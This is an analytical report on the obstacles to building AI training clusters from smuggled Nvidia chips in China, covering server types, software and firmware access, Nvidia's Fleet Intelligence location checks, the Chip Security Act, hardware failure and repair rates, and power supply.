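Buyers can avoid these complications by getting Blackwell chips in air-cooled eight-GPU servers. Nvidia's own model, the DGX B200, weighs at most 142.4 kg and is 44 cm high, according to the company. Nine of them hold as many GPUs as an NVL72 rack and together weigh about 1,280 kg, not much less than the rack. But each server works on its own, needs no coolant supply, and takes only eight GPUs out of service when it fails.

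The drawback of using B200s outside rack-scale systems is that experts exchange data more slowly during training. If none of this traffic overlapped with computation, a Grok 4-sized run on a model like DeepSeek-V3 would need about 81,000 B200s with the faster network cards, or 102,000 with the slower ones, instead of 64,000 in racks. Good engineering would reduce both numbers. A model that uses every parameter for every token would lose much less, because it has no expert traffic.

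More memory per chip also helps, because a developer could put more experts in each server and keep more of their traffic on NVLink. Nvidia lists 1,152 GB for the four B300s in a GB300 tray, so eight would have about 2.3 terabytes, 3.6 times as much as an H100 server.

Eight-GPU servers have already been good enough for frontier training, since xAI trained Grok 3 on H100s. The penalty for using them could grow if leading laboratories design their models around groups of 72 chips, because developers with smaller servers would struggle to copy those designs. DeepSeek adapted its model to the H800's slow NVLink, and a buyer of smuggled chips would probably find a similar adaptation easier than finding and running 900 racks.

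## Firmware, drivers and location checks

Software currently does little to stop anyone from building a cluster of smuggled chips. Nvidia gives away most of the programs that a training run needs, and says it cannot switch off a chip in the wrong country. Its location software works only on machines whose owners install it. Later chips could be different, because Congress is close to requiring a way to check where exported AI chips are.

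### The software a cluster depends on

| Software | What it does | Where an owner usually gets it |
|---|---|---|
| GPU driver | Lets the operating system use the accelerators | Nvidia's public repository |
| CUDA and NCCL, Nvidia's communication library | Run calculations on the chips and move data between them | Public downloads |
| Fabric Manager and related NVLink software | Sets up routes through the NVLink switches | Nvidia's public repository |
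| GPU and board firmware | Starts the chips and controls their basic operation | The server maker, or Nvidia for its own servers |
| Server management firmware | Lets an administrator monitor and restart a machine remotely | The server maker |

The upper software layers are easy to get. NVIDIA's *RPM Installation*, a setup page for its monitoring software, describes the usual procedure, in which an administrator adds NVIDIA's package repository to a Linux server and installs the software with ordinary commands. The repository comes in network and local versions, so a server can also install from a stored copy. However, Hopper servers use Fabric Manager and Blackwell servers use a newer NVLink package, and NVIDIA requires whichever package a server uses to come from the same release branch as the driver.

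Firmware, the low-level code stored on the hardware, can be harder to get. Much of it is specific to one server model, so it normally comes from the server's manufacturer. Some manufacturers post it on open download pages, while others ask for a registered product or a support contract. A diverted server arrives with working firmware, so its owner needs the manufacturer only for updates.

Updates matter more as a cluster grows. In a technical post from May 2026, NVIDIA advises operators to check that drivers, firmware and start-up settings match across all their machines, so that results are reproducible. If the 1,250 servers of a ten-thousand-chip cluster came through several brokers, they may come from several makers and carry different firmware, and the owner would need the right update for each model. This is tedious, but probably much easier than tuning the network.

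A cluster that stays on old software keeps its current speed. Programs that trained a model in 2025 can train a similar one in 2027. The main loss is support for newer chips, since a driver from before the B300's release cannot run a B300. Otherwise, old versions stay usable for years. For example, Nvidia's monitoring software still works with driver version 510, from early 2022.

Old software also keeps its security flaws. In October 2026 Lava, an Israeli security company, disclosed one in DCGM Exporter, a widely used Nvidia program that reports the condition of a server's chips. According to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs*, the flaw let an attacker crash the monitoring without logging in, and Nvidia fixed it in version 4.8.2. An owner without the update would risk missing failing chips, which is a nuisance in a long training run but does not prevent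 one.

### Whether Nvidia can switch off a chip

In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. The regulator worried that the chips might contain back doors for tracking them or shutting them down. At the time, some American commentators and policymakers were proposing kill switches in exported chips to limit misuse.

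In an August statement reported by Export Compliance Daily (2025), Nvidia said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", arguing that hackers could exploit them too. In December, it added that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology.

Nvidia has a commercial reason to say this, since foreign customers would avoid a chip that an American company could turn off. Outsiders can check part of the claim because the code for Nvidia's monitoring agent is public, but they cannot inspect everything inside the chip. Smuggling cases offer better evidence. Despite the size of the trade, none of the cases described in press reports or indictments involves Nvidia disabling a chip remotely.

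Nvidia says it gives no support to data centres built on smuggled chips, according to Mezha's *У США заарештували двох громадян Китаю за контрабанду найсучасніших ШІ-чипів NVIDIA*. It could also close a data centre owner's account for its cloud services, but training on the owner's own servers does not require those services. If Nvidia added a location check to a future driver, the check would affect only the machines that installed that driver.

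### What Fleet Intelligence verifies

Nvidia's main technical measure against smuggling is Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service that it announced in December 2025 and released in May 2026. A software agent on each server sends data on temperature, power, usage and errors to a cloud service that Nvidia manages. The agent can read this data but cannot change how the server works.

The customer has to enrol each machine. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* explains that an administrator logs in to an Nvidia account, creates a token and uses it to connect the agent. The machine then appears on the customer's dashboard within about five minutes.

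The identity check is the stronger of the two. Once a day, or on request, the agent collects measurements of each GPU's configuration, signed with a certificate stored on the chip. An Nvidia service compares them with Nvidia's reference values for that firmware version and returns a pass or a fail. A pass shows that the chip is genuine and its firmware is unaltered. The check works on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation, but not on Hopper chips such as the H100 and H200, which can still join the service without it.

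It is less clear how the tool checks location. According to the user guide, the customer creates "compute zones" for data centres, states or countries and assigns machines to them by hand. A new machine starts as "unassigned", and the guide describes no separate test of whether the customer has chosen the right zone. However, Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) cites a Reuters report from December 2025 that Nvidia could estimate which country a chip is in from how long the chip takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers. When Nvidia announced in November 2026 that the tool would verify location for US audits, it did not explain which method the audits would use.

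The timing method rests on a physical limit. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second, so a reply sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server that contacted it:

**maximum distance = round-trip time × 200,000 km per second ÷ 2**

Each millisecond of round-trip time therefore corresponds to a distance of at most 100 km. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is no more than 500 km away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away, but not in Hong Kong, about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. The identity check is also needed to confirm that the reply came from the chip in question.

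Real replies are slower than the limit because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). This is usually enough to identify the country, but it would not reveal that a server in Malaysia had moved from its declared owner to an undeclared one nearby.

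### Who sees the data, and who has to use the tool

Press accounts disagree about how much Nvidia learns. TechSpot wrote that the company could see whether its chips appeared in a forbidden region but could not deactivate them. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* quotes TechCrunch as reporting that Fleet Intelligence "does not provide data directly to Nvidia and cannot unilaterally identify smuggled inventory".

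That is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's description of a cloud service that it manages. World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* offers the most plausible reading, which is that the data go to a platform Nvidia runs, but the customer uses them to prove compliance and Nvidia does not search them for smugglers on its own initiative. If so, the limit is partly a matter of policy, which Nvidia or the US government could change. The second half of TechCrunch's statement would still be true, because a smuggled server sends no data if its owner never enrolled it.

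On 6 November 2026, Bloomberg reported that Nvidia was requiring new cloud partners in South-East Asia to adopt the tool to receive official partner status. On 30 November, Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) reports that the start date, the chip generations covered and the penalty for refusing were still unknown.

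A sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a base in Malaysia, said he would gladly promise to install Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool if that helped his customers get approval (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling In New*). He was more worried that the new export licences would slow business with honest buyers across the region.

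The service covered more than 100,000 GPUs when Nvidia announced the wider requirement. Megaspeed alone had imported at least 136,000. A month before the announcement, an Nvidia spokesperson mentioned "tens of millions of GPUs" in service in approved countries, so the service probably covered at most about 1% of them.

The requirement could also help in cases like Megaspeed's. With Fleet Intelligence, a neocloud in its position would have to explain why some 50,000 of its chips were not reporting. The gap would not prove smuggling, since some chips might be switched off in a warehouse, but auditors would find it sooner and know how many chips to look for. A signed reply is also harder to dispute than a visual inspection. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants deceived inspectors about the hardware on site.

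Resellers and brokers are a larger gap, because a company that never operates the chips has nothing to enrol. For now the tool is mainly a check on legitimate customers outside China. It could reduce the supply of chips to smugglers, but it does not interfere with existing clusters in China.

### The B300s on Chinese addresses

DCGM Exporter, a different Nvidia program, has already revealed hardware that may be in China. On 22 October 2026, Lava said it had found 32 Blackwell B300s through copies of the program that anyone could read over the internet without a password. These copies listed the exact chip models and their unique identifiers. Location databases placed the internet addresses in China, and The Information reported that they belonged to China Telecom, a state-owned carrier.

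The B300s were among 4,724 Nvidia GPUs that Lava found on Chinese addresses. Only 374 of these were Blackwells, and about 86% of the Blackwells were in groups of eight, which suggests roughly 40 servers. More than 1,300 of the other chips were gaming cards.

*Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, from Tom's Hardware, overstates the evidence in its headline and places the chips in China Telecom's "server racks". An internet address identifies a connection, and a carrier's addresses often belong to its customers. Lava warned that the location of an address "is not definitive", because the hardware could be in another country and send its traffic through China, and said that the finding did not establish an export violation. The B300s might be in a China Telecom building, a customer's building elsewhere in China, or abroad.

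The finding is even weaker evidence of the size of any cluster. Thirty-two chips would fill four servers, and Lava did not show that those servers worked together. The survey also reached only operators who had left their monitoring open, so it cannot give a total for China. Nvidia did not deny the finding, but its spokesperson said that recent court cases involved diversion of "less than one half of one percent" of controlled products and called smuggling "a nonfactor". Court cases include only smuggling that investigators have detected, so this figure is a poor guide to the total amount smuggled.

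If the chips are in China, the finding shows that their owners could run Nvidia's current software on its recent hardware, because they had working drivers and had installed one of Nvidia's standard monitoring tools. This is consistent with how openly Nvidia distributes these programs.

Reporters traced the GB300 rack in Shanghai through its loan documents, without any data from the chips. So far, paperwork and careless configuration have produced more public evidence about chips inside China than Nvidia's location software has.

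### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would turn location checks from a company's policy into a legal requirement. Its supporters introduced it in May 2025 and said the necessary technology already existed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Nvidia may have been more confident in private. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had answered technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster has an interest in presenting his bill as practical,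 but Nvidia's later promise to verify locations with Fleet Intelligence supports his account, at least for chips whose owners cooperate.

The bill may lead to something weaker than signal-based tracking. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), accepts software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, including "periodic on-site audits", and lets the Commerce Department choose among them. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the text does not call for surprise inspections. The department would have up to a year to impose the requirement. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that CSET concluded in September 2026 that signal-based checks were the cheapest option, and that MIT Technology Review described them as the hardest to evade.

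The bill was close to passing by early December 2026. The Senate had already included it in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill amid* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to* reports that the last senator whose approval was needed gave it on 3 December, with minimal changes to the text. Congress still had to pass the final defence package, which it has done every year for half a century. If the bill became law that month with its one-year deadline intact, the requirement could start as late as December 2027.

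Even then, the law would only help the authorities find chips. It would not let anyone disable them, and it would not add a security mechanism to chips already in China. Its main effect would be on the supply of smuggled chips, because a buyer abroad who resold thousands of servers would have more trouble accounting for them.

Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced processor. Each chip would have to verify its licence before it could connect. This is much closer to the kill switch that Nvidia opposes, and it would make software a direct obstacle to a smuggled cluster if the mechanism was secure and Congress accepted the risk to honest users. The requirement would probably apply only to new chips, so a smuggler could still use older ones. Those would be enough for many smaller training runs, but they would soon be too few for frontier training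 if the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year.

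## Hardware failures and repair without the manufacturer

Nvidia's main practical argument against smuggled clusters is that their owners get no help when the hardware breaks. On 24 July 2025, after the Financial Times reported on the black market in its chips, the company called data centres built from smuggled products "a losing proposition, both technically and economically". It said data centres need service and support, which it provides only for authorised products, according to CNBC's *Nvidia addresses AI chip smuggling, says bootleg datacenters are a ‘losing proposition’*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal* quotes a later version of the statement that adds "updates" to service and support, though anyone can download much of Nvidia's software.

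Nvidia gave no figures, and it has an interest in making smuggling look futile. Failure data from large training runs only partly support its claim. A cluster of ten thousand chips would be somewhat more expensive without manufacturer support. At a hundred thousand chips, failures are so frequent that a run could lose most of its time, but the owner's software would matter more than a support contract in limiting that loss.

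### How often a large cluster fails

The usual baseline is Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one about every three hours. GPU problems caused 268 of them: 148 faulty GPUs, 91 memory faults and 29 others. Software bugs caused 54, and network switches and cables caused 35. (The GPU share is 64% by these counts, although the paper gives 58.7%.)

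Most interruptions do not require the manufacturer's help. Meta's automation handled nearly all of its interruptions, and staff had to step in significantly only three times. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines failures in 19 jobs that each used at least 9,600 GPUs. Removing the suspect machine resolved 33% of the failures, retrying 23%, and undoing a recent code change 9%.

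In a coherent training run, one failed chip normally stops all the others, so the time between failures shrinks in proportion to the size of the cluster:

**time between failures = chip-hours per failure ÷ number of chips**

Meta's run had one failure per 50,700 chip-hours, so a single chip would run for almost six years between interruptions. At the same rate, a cluster of 1,000 chips would have a failure about every two days, one of 10,000 every five hours, and one of 100,000 every 30 minutes. *MCCL* (2026) cites a similar estimate for network links alone. If each link lasted five years on average, the first failure in a 100,000-GPU cluster would come in less than half an hour.

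Other clusters have had very different failure rates. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a Meta figure of 7.9 hours between failures for 1,024-GPU jobs on the company's older A100 research clusters. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. ByteDance's tools resolved 155 failures during a three-month run on 9,600 Hopper chips.

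The most detailed source on Blackwell failures is *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) by Lablup, a Korean software company that helped run a cluster of 504 B200s. The cluster had 17 failure events in 55 days. Five were NVLink errors, the most common identified type. Training sessions used 480 chips at a time and ended abnormally about once every 56 hours.

| Cluster | Chips in the job | Time between failures | Same rate at 100,000 chips |
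|---|---|---|---|
| Meta research, A100 | 1,024 | 7.9 hours | 5 minutes |
| Korean cluster, B200 | 480 | 56 hours | 16 minutes |
| Meta, Llama 3.1, H100 | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 30 minutes |
| Meta, later job | about 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 50 minutes |
| ByteDance, Hopper | 9,600 | 14 hours | 80 minutes |

The rows are not exactly comparable, because the Korean figure includes some sessions that operators ended themselves and ByteDance's may leave out failures that a simple restart fixed. Still, Meta's rate per server fell by about 40% between its Llama 3.1 run and the later one. Salpekar and colleagues attribute the drop to work on specific GPU faults and to aggressively removing malfunctioning chips, both of which an owner can do without Nvidia.

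In the largest clusters, failures may be more frequent than they would be if they rose only in proportion to the number of GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues put the interval between failures at 18 minutes for about 100,000 GPUs, whereas scaling up the rate from their 32,000-GPU job would give 50 minutes. They call the 18-minute figure an estimate in one place and production data in another, so it is unclear how directly Meta measured it.

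### Checkpoints and restarts

A training cluster protects itself by saving checkpoints, which are complete copies of the model and the state of its training. After a failure, it loads the last checkpoint and repeats whatever work it had done since. Frequent checkpoints take time to save, and infrequent ones leave more work to repeat. A failure strikes halfway through an interval on average, so the share of time lost is roughly:

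**share lost = checkpoint time ÷ interval + interval ÷ (2 × time between failures)**

Young's formula gives the interval that makes this loss smallest:

**best interval = √(2 × checkpoint time × time between failures)**

At the Llama 3.1 failure rate, a cluster of 16,384 chips that takes one minute to save a checkpoint should save one every 19 minutes. It then uses about 5% of its time saving checkpoints and another 5% repeating work lost to failures. The table also includes a case with twice that failure rate, to represent worn or badly handled hardware. The doubling is an assumption, since nobody has published failure rates for smuggled chips.

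| Chips | Failure rate | Time between failures | Best interval | Lost to saving and repeated work | Useful time with ten-minute restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | Llama 3.1 | 186 minutes | 19 minutes | 10% | 85% |
| 16,384 | doubled | 93 minutes | 14 minutes | 15% | 77% |
| 100,000 | Llama 3.1 | 30 minutes | 8 minutes | 26% | 55% |
| 100,000 | doubled | 15 minutes | 5.5 minutes | 36% | 35% |

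The last column assumes that failures occur at random, including during restarts, when they destroy no new work. Simply subtracting the time for a full restart and lost work for every failure, even one that occurs during another restart, would give similar figures for 16,384 chips but much lower ones for 100,000. Doubling the failure rate lengthens a run by about 10% on 16,384 chips and by more than 50% on 100,000.

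Meta's experience at this scale falls between the last two rows. Salpekar and colleagues calculate that, with a failure every 18 minutes and restarts of up to ten minutes, ordinary training would be productive only 44% of the time. Meta has this problem even though it buys its chips openly and can get help from their makers, so a support contract does not solve it.

To reduce the time lost to chip failures, Meta changed its training software to divide about 98,000 H100s into 12 groups, each with its own copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group of 8,192 restarts, and the others continue after a short pause. By Meta's calculation, this cut the time the whole cluster stops after a failure from ten minutes to three and raised productive time to 80%. Meta ran only one short experiment at full scale because it could not spare the chips for more.

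Faster checkpoints also help. In the Korean cluster, each checkpoint took 18 to 32 seconds. ByteDance keeps copies of its checkpoints in the memory of other servers, and in tests on up to 16,384 L20s, a weaker Nvidia chip, each save paused training for at most 0.04 seconds. Even with a one-second pause, the 26% loss in the table would fall to about 3%. A developer who could copy both companies' methods would remove most of the penalty, but each took a large team of specialists to build.

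### Machines that slow down or miscalculate

A server that slows down without crashing is harder to notice than one that crashes, and it can delay the whole cluster for much longer. Lablup cites a study of clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs, in which 59% of jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs had such slow machines and finished 35% late on average.

Unreliable servers also tend to stay unreliable. Three of the 63 servers in the Korean cluster accounted for more than half of the times a server sat out a large job, often because operators had set it aside. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese phone maker vivo, found that machines that had failed once were more likely to fail again, even after repair. An owner can therefore lower the failure rate by discarding the worst servers, though this is harder for a company that bought each machine from a smuggler than for one that can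 order replacements.

The hardest faults to find are silent ones, where a chip returns wrong answers without an error message. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, these numerical faults caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced them to seven servers, but the investigations took several hours to several days. Wan and colleagues found that Nvidia's diagnostic tool caught only 70% of faults, so ByteDance wrote further tests that compare each machine's output with a known answer.

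Manufacturer support should be most valuable here, because Nvidia knows its chips better than any customer does. Even so, both companies had to build their own tools. A buyer of used or roughly handled chips would probably see more of these faults and usually have fewer people able to trace them.

### Spares for a year

The Llama 3.1 data give a rough ceiling on how many chips would need replacing. If every one of the 268 GPU-related interruptions had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost 11% of its chips in a year. At the same rate, a smuggled cluster of 1,000 chips would need up to 110 replacements a year, a cluster of 10,000 up to 1,100, and a cluster of 100,000 up to 11,000.

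The need for replacements is probably much smaller, because a reset clears many GPU errors. Lablup describes only one GPU replacement during the 55 days. That would be a little over 1% a year, but one case is too few to establish a rate.

The owner also needs spare servers to replace those away for repair. The number away at any time is the number that fail each day times the days each repair takes. Vivo cut its daily hardware failure rate from 2% to 0.1%. The lower rate is about 3% a month, within the 2% to 5% range that IBM reported for its own clusters, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026).

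*Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) assumes that a company replaces failed hardware in three to five days, but suggests that parts in high demand may take longer. At vivo's lower failure rate, a 10,000-chip cluster would then have about six of its 1,250 servers out of service at once. Assuming instead that an unofficial repair takes a month, about 38 would be out of service, and a 100,000-chip cluster would be missing about 375 servers, or 3,000 chips. With month-long repairs and vivo's original failure rate of 2% a day, more than a third of the servers would be out of service at any time, and the cluster would be close to useless.

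A job that needs all its servers at once can be delayed if spares run short. The Korean cluster had three spare servers for every 60 in use, and some automatic restarts failed for hours because fewer than 60 working servers were available. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a 480-GPU run with hardware trouble almost every week, for which the team kept four spare servers. Larger clusters need proportionally fewer spares, provided someone keeps replenishing them. ByteDance calculated that four are enough for a job on 1,024 machines in 99% of cases.

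### The repair trade in China

Owners in China can have some broken chips repaired instead of replacing them. In July 2025 Reuters found that about a dozen small companies in China were repairing advanced Nvidia chips, mainly H100s and A100s. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), which carries the report, describes two of them, both in Shenzhen. One had fixed gaming GPUs for 15 years before it took on AI chips in late 2024. It now repairs up to 500 a month and tests them in a room for 256 servers, under conditions like those in a customer's data centre. The other, which used to rent out GPUs, repairs up to 200 a month.

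The first company charges 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per chip, and the second charges about 10% of the chip's original price. Even 1,100 repairs a year at $2,800 each would cost about $3 million, less than 1% of the cost of 10,000 smuggled H100s. Buying 1,100 replacements at the black-market price of about $50,000 each would cost about $55 million.

The repair firms test software, fix fans, diagnose and repair circuit boards and memory, and replace broken parts. Nothing in Reuters' account suggests that they can repair a damaged processor, which would take a chip factory. Memory faults may also be harder to fix than that account implies, because an H100's memory sits in the same package as its processor. The GPU can replace a limited number of faulty memory rows with spares, but after too many replacements in one area, the owner has to replace the GPU. A repair firm might then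 use the broken GPU for parts.

These companies have enough capacity for a mid-sized cluster. At the 11% ceiling, 10,000 chips would need at most 92 repairs a month, less than a fifth of what the larger company can handle. A cluster of 100,000 could need 920, more than the two companies' combined capacity of 700, so its owner would have to hire several of the other firms or set up an in-house workshop. It is also unclear how well any of these firms can repair Blackwell chips, which reached the Chinese black market in quantity only in May 2025.

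Demand for repairs should grow as the chips age. Industry sources told Reuters that a GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, and that some H100s and A100s in China had been running around the clock for years and were failing more often. These remarks partly support the doubled failure rate for old stock, but a new B200 in its original packaging may fail no more often than a legal one.

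### Warranties, sellers' promises and skilled operators

Outside China, Nvidia usually replaces defective GPUs under a three-year warranty, according to Reuters' sources. It cannot legally repair or replace restricted products in China, so the owner of a smuggled chip bears the whole risk of failure. That risk costs the owner at most 11% of the purchase price a year, or a third over three years. If local firms could repair nearly everything, the cost would be closer to 1% a year.

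*Nvidia's flagship chips pour into China via gray channels* (Lee and Li) reports that Chinese vendors advertise testing and after-sales support on social media. *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* (Wu and Olcott, 2025) describes buyers who check the servers on the spot before taking them away.

A short test can reveal a dead chip, but not one that is slowly wearing out. One GPU in the Korean cluster had increasing memory faults for weeks, all of which it corrected automatically, before its server stopped detecting it. After-sales support also depends on the seller's willingness to honour it. Gate of the Era, one of the largest B200 sellers, was only a few months old, and when Wu and Olcott's newspaper visited its registered office, the company had not yet moved in.

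The best Chinese operators could manage without much of the manufacturer's support. ByteDance kept its 9,600-GPU run productive for up to 97% of the time over three months, and vivo reports 99% on a cluster of thousands of GPUs. Neither company's paper says the hardware was smuggled, but the methods they describe would work on any Nvidia servers of the same kind.

However, the most skilled companies may not own the smuggled chips. Wu and Olcott found that leading Chinese AI companies with global operations could not legally put such chips in their own data centres. The main buyers were third-party data-centre operators, which sold computing services. A leading developer could rent a cluster from one of them and run its own software, but it would depend on the operator to replace failed machines quickly.

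The Korean cluster is a fair example of how much outside help can matter. At first, loading the training data onto all 60 servers took more than eight hours, a problem that had not appeared in tests on two to four servers. Staff from Nvidia and four other organisations traced it to the way the servers read from shared storage, and cut the loading time to under eight minutes. Much of the fix was in the storage system and the developer's data files, and an owner of smuggled chips could still buy that kind of help in China.

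### The cost of missing support at each scale

In a cluster of a thousand chips, the lack of manufacturer support would be only a nuisance. Failures would come about once a day even at the doubled rate. If each checkpoint took one minute to save, checkpointing and redoing lost work would take less than 4% of the run's time. A few spare servers and a repair shop in Shenzhen would handle most of the remaining problems.

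In a cluster of ten thousand chips, doing repairs without the manufacturer adds a noticeable but bearable cost. Doubling the failure rate would reduce useful time from about 89% to 83%, so a run would take 7% longer. The owner would also want about 6% more servers to cover month-long repairs, and might have to replace up to 6% of the chips over 100 days. Altogether, finishing on time would take about a fifth more chips, adding roughly $100 million to a $500 million purchase. A buyer already willing to pay black-market prices might accept that.

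Under the same assumptions, a cluster of 100,000 chips would need about 75% more hardware, and the extra 75,000 chips would have to come from the same limited black market. A less capable team could fail altogether. Restarts in the Korean cluster took 33 minutes on average, which was harmless with 56 hours between failures. At 100,000 chips, restarts that slow would leave about 26% of the time for useful work at the Llama 3.1 failure rate. At the doubled rate, they would leave only 8%, and a run needing 100 days of productive computing would take more than three years.

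## Power, cooling and buildings

A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs a site of about 200 megawatts (MW). China added that much generating capacity roughly every three hours in 2025, so electricity is unlikely to stop anyone from running smuggled chips at any of the three scales. Suitable buildings are scarcer, especially for liquid-cooled racks, and building a new campus for the largest cluster would take one and a half to three years.

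### How much power a site needs

The calculation starts with the maximum power draw of a whole server. NVIDIA lists 10.2 kilowatts (kW) for its eight-H100 server, or about 1.28 kW per chip, and up to 14.3 kW for its eight-B200 server, or 1.79 kW per chip. Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds 14% for the network, storage and management computers, which gives the site's IT power. Cooling and electrical losses add to that. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of the whole site's capacity to its IT power, and Epoch AI assumes it is 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for other operators.

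**site power = chips × server power per chip × 1.14 × peak PUE**

| Chips | H100: IT power | H100: whole site | B200: IT power | B200: whole site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.5 MW | 1.7 to 2.0 MW | 2.0 MW | 2.4 to 2.9 MW |
| 10,000 | 15 MW | 17 to 20 MW | 20 MW | 24 to 29 MW |
| 100,000 | 145 MW | 174 to 203 MW | 204 MW | 245 to 285 MW |

A B200 draws 40% more power than an H100 but does 2.3 times the arithmetic, so it needs about 38% less power for the same computation. Matching Grok 4's training run in 100 days would take 64,000 B200s drawing 130 MW of IT power, or 146,000 H100s drawing 212 MW.

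The 14% allowance looks about right. NVIDIA's data-centre guide (2023) puts the peak power of a cluster of 1,016 H100s at 1.44 MW. Servers account for 90% of this and switches for 8%, so everything outside the servers adds 11% to the servers' own power. A larger cluster needs more switches per chip. At NVIDIA's peak of 1.72 kW per switch, the 7,800 switches of a 100,000-chip network would draw about 13 MW and bring the total to 147 MW, close to the table's figure.

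Known sites give similar results. Epoch AI's *xAI QTS Atlanta* lists 12,448 H100s and A100s on 17 MW of IT power, or about 14 MW per 10,000 chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* gives 139 MW for the first 100,000 H100s at xAI's Memphis site. That estimate doubles exactly when the number of chips doubles, so it was probably calculated much as we do here, not measured. Anthropic's announcement that it was renting the site is a better check, because it gives more than 300 MW for over 220,000 GPUs. With Epoch AI's breakdown of the chips, the method used here gives 352 MW, so the method may overestimate slightly.

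Catching up with the present frontier would take far more power. If the largest run has grown fivefold since Grok 4, matching it would take 730,000 H100s, which would draw about 1,060 MW. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists the New Carlisle site that Amazon built for Anthropic as the largest it tracked in November 2026, at about 1,037 MW.

### Electricity in China

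*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) ranks China ahead of the G7 countries and their partners in energy, but behind them in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure.

China added 543 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity in 2025, according to The Star's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025, data shows* (2026). Growth slowed in 2026 but remained large. Total capacity rose from 3,890 GW at the end of 2025 (pv magazine, *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025*, 2026) to 4,160 GW ten months later (WAM, *China’s installed power capacity reaches 4.16 billion kilowatts*, 2026).

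These totals overstate the spare supply, because about four-fifths of the 2025 additions were solar and wind, and a training cluster runs day and night. But even if the new plants averaged a tenth of their rated output, one year's additions could supply about 270 sites of 200 MW. Coal and gas plants, which can run at night, also have spare capacity. The Business Times' *China’s fossil fuel power tips towards annual drop on green boom* (2026) reports that coal and gas generation fell by 0.1% in the first ten months of 2026 because wind and solar were displacing it.

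China has the least spare power when demand peaks. Demand reached a record 1,551 GW on 14 July 2026, according to *China's electricity generation capacity hits 4.04 billion kilowatts by end-June* (2026) in the state-run newspaper Global Times. Officials want enough reliable supply by 2030 to leave a 10% margin at the peak, according to ITHome's *截至 10 月底，我国累计发电装机容量同比增长 10.9%*. At the 2026 peak, 10% would be 155 GW, several hundred times what a 100,000-chip site needs. Chinese data centres used 9.9 terawatt-hours in October 2026, according to official figures in Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka ve elektrikli araçlar Çin’in elektrik tüketimini artırdı*. That is an average of about 13 GW, so one 100,000-chip site would add 1.5% to the data centres' demand.

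A national power surplus is of little use to a data centre with a weak local grid connection, but government policy reduces this problem by steering data centres towards the surplus. Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China’s Renewables Excess Capacity?*, describes how the energy plan for 2026 to 2030 treats computing as a way to absorb unused wind and solar power, and encourages direct connections between data centres and clean power plants. The largest clusters are in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia. Their distance from most users can delay responses during inference but does not affect a training run on a single site.

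Electricity is also cheap compared with the chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives an average price of $90.70 per megawatt-hour in 2022 and $56 in some regions in 2025. The first price is an average and the second covers only some regions, so the fall is probably smaller than it appears. A 200 MW site running for 100 days would use 480,000 megawatt-hours, costing between $27 million and $44 million, while the 100,000 H100s would cost about $5 billion at black-market prices. Some local governments offer data centres free electricity quotas and operating subsidies, as The Decoder reports of Xinjiang, but free power for the whole run would save the owner less than 1% of the price of the chips.

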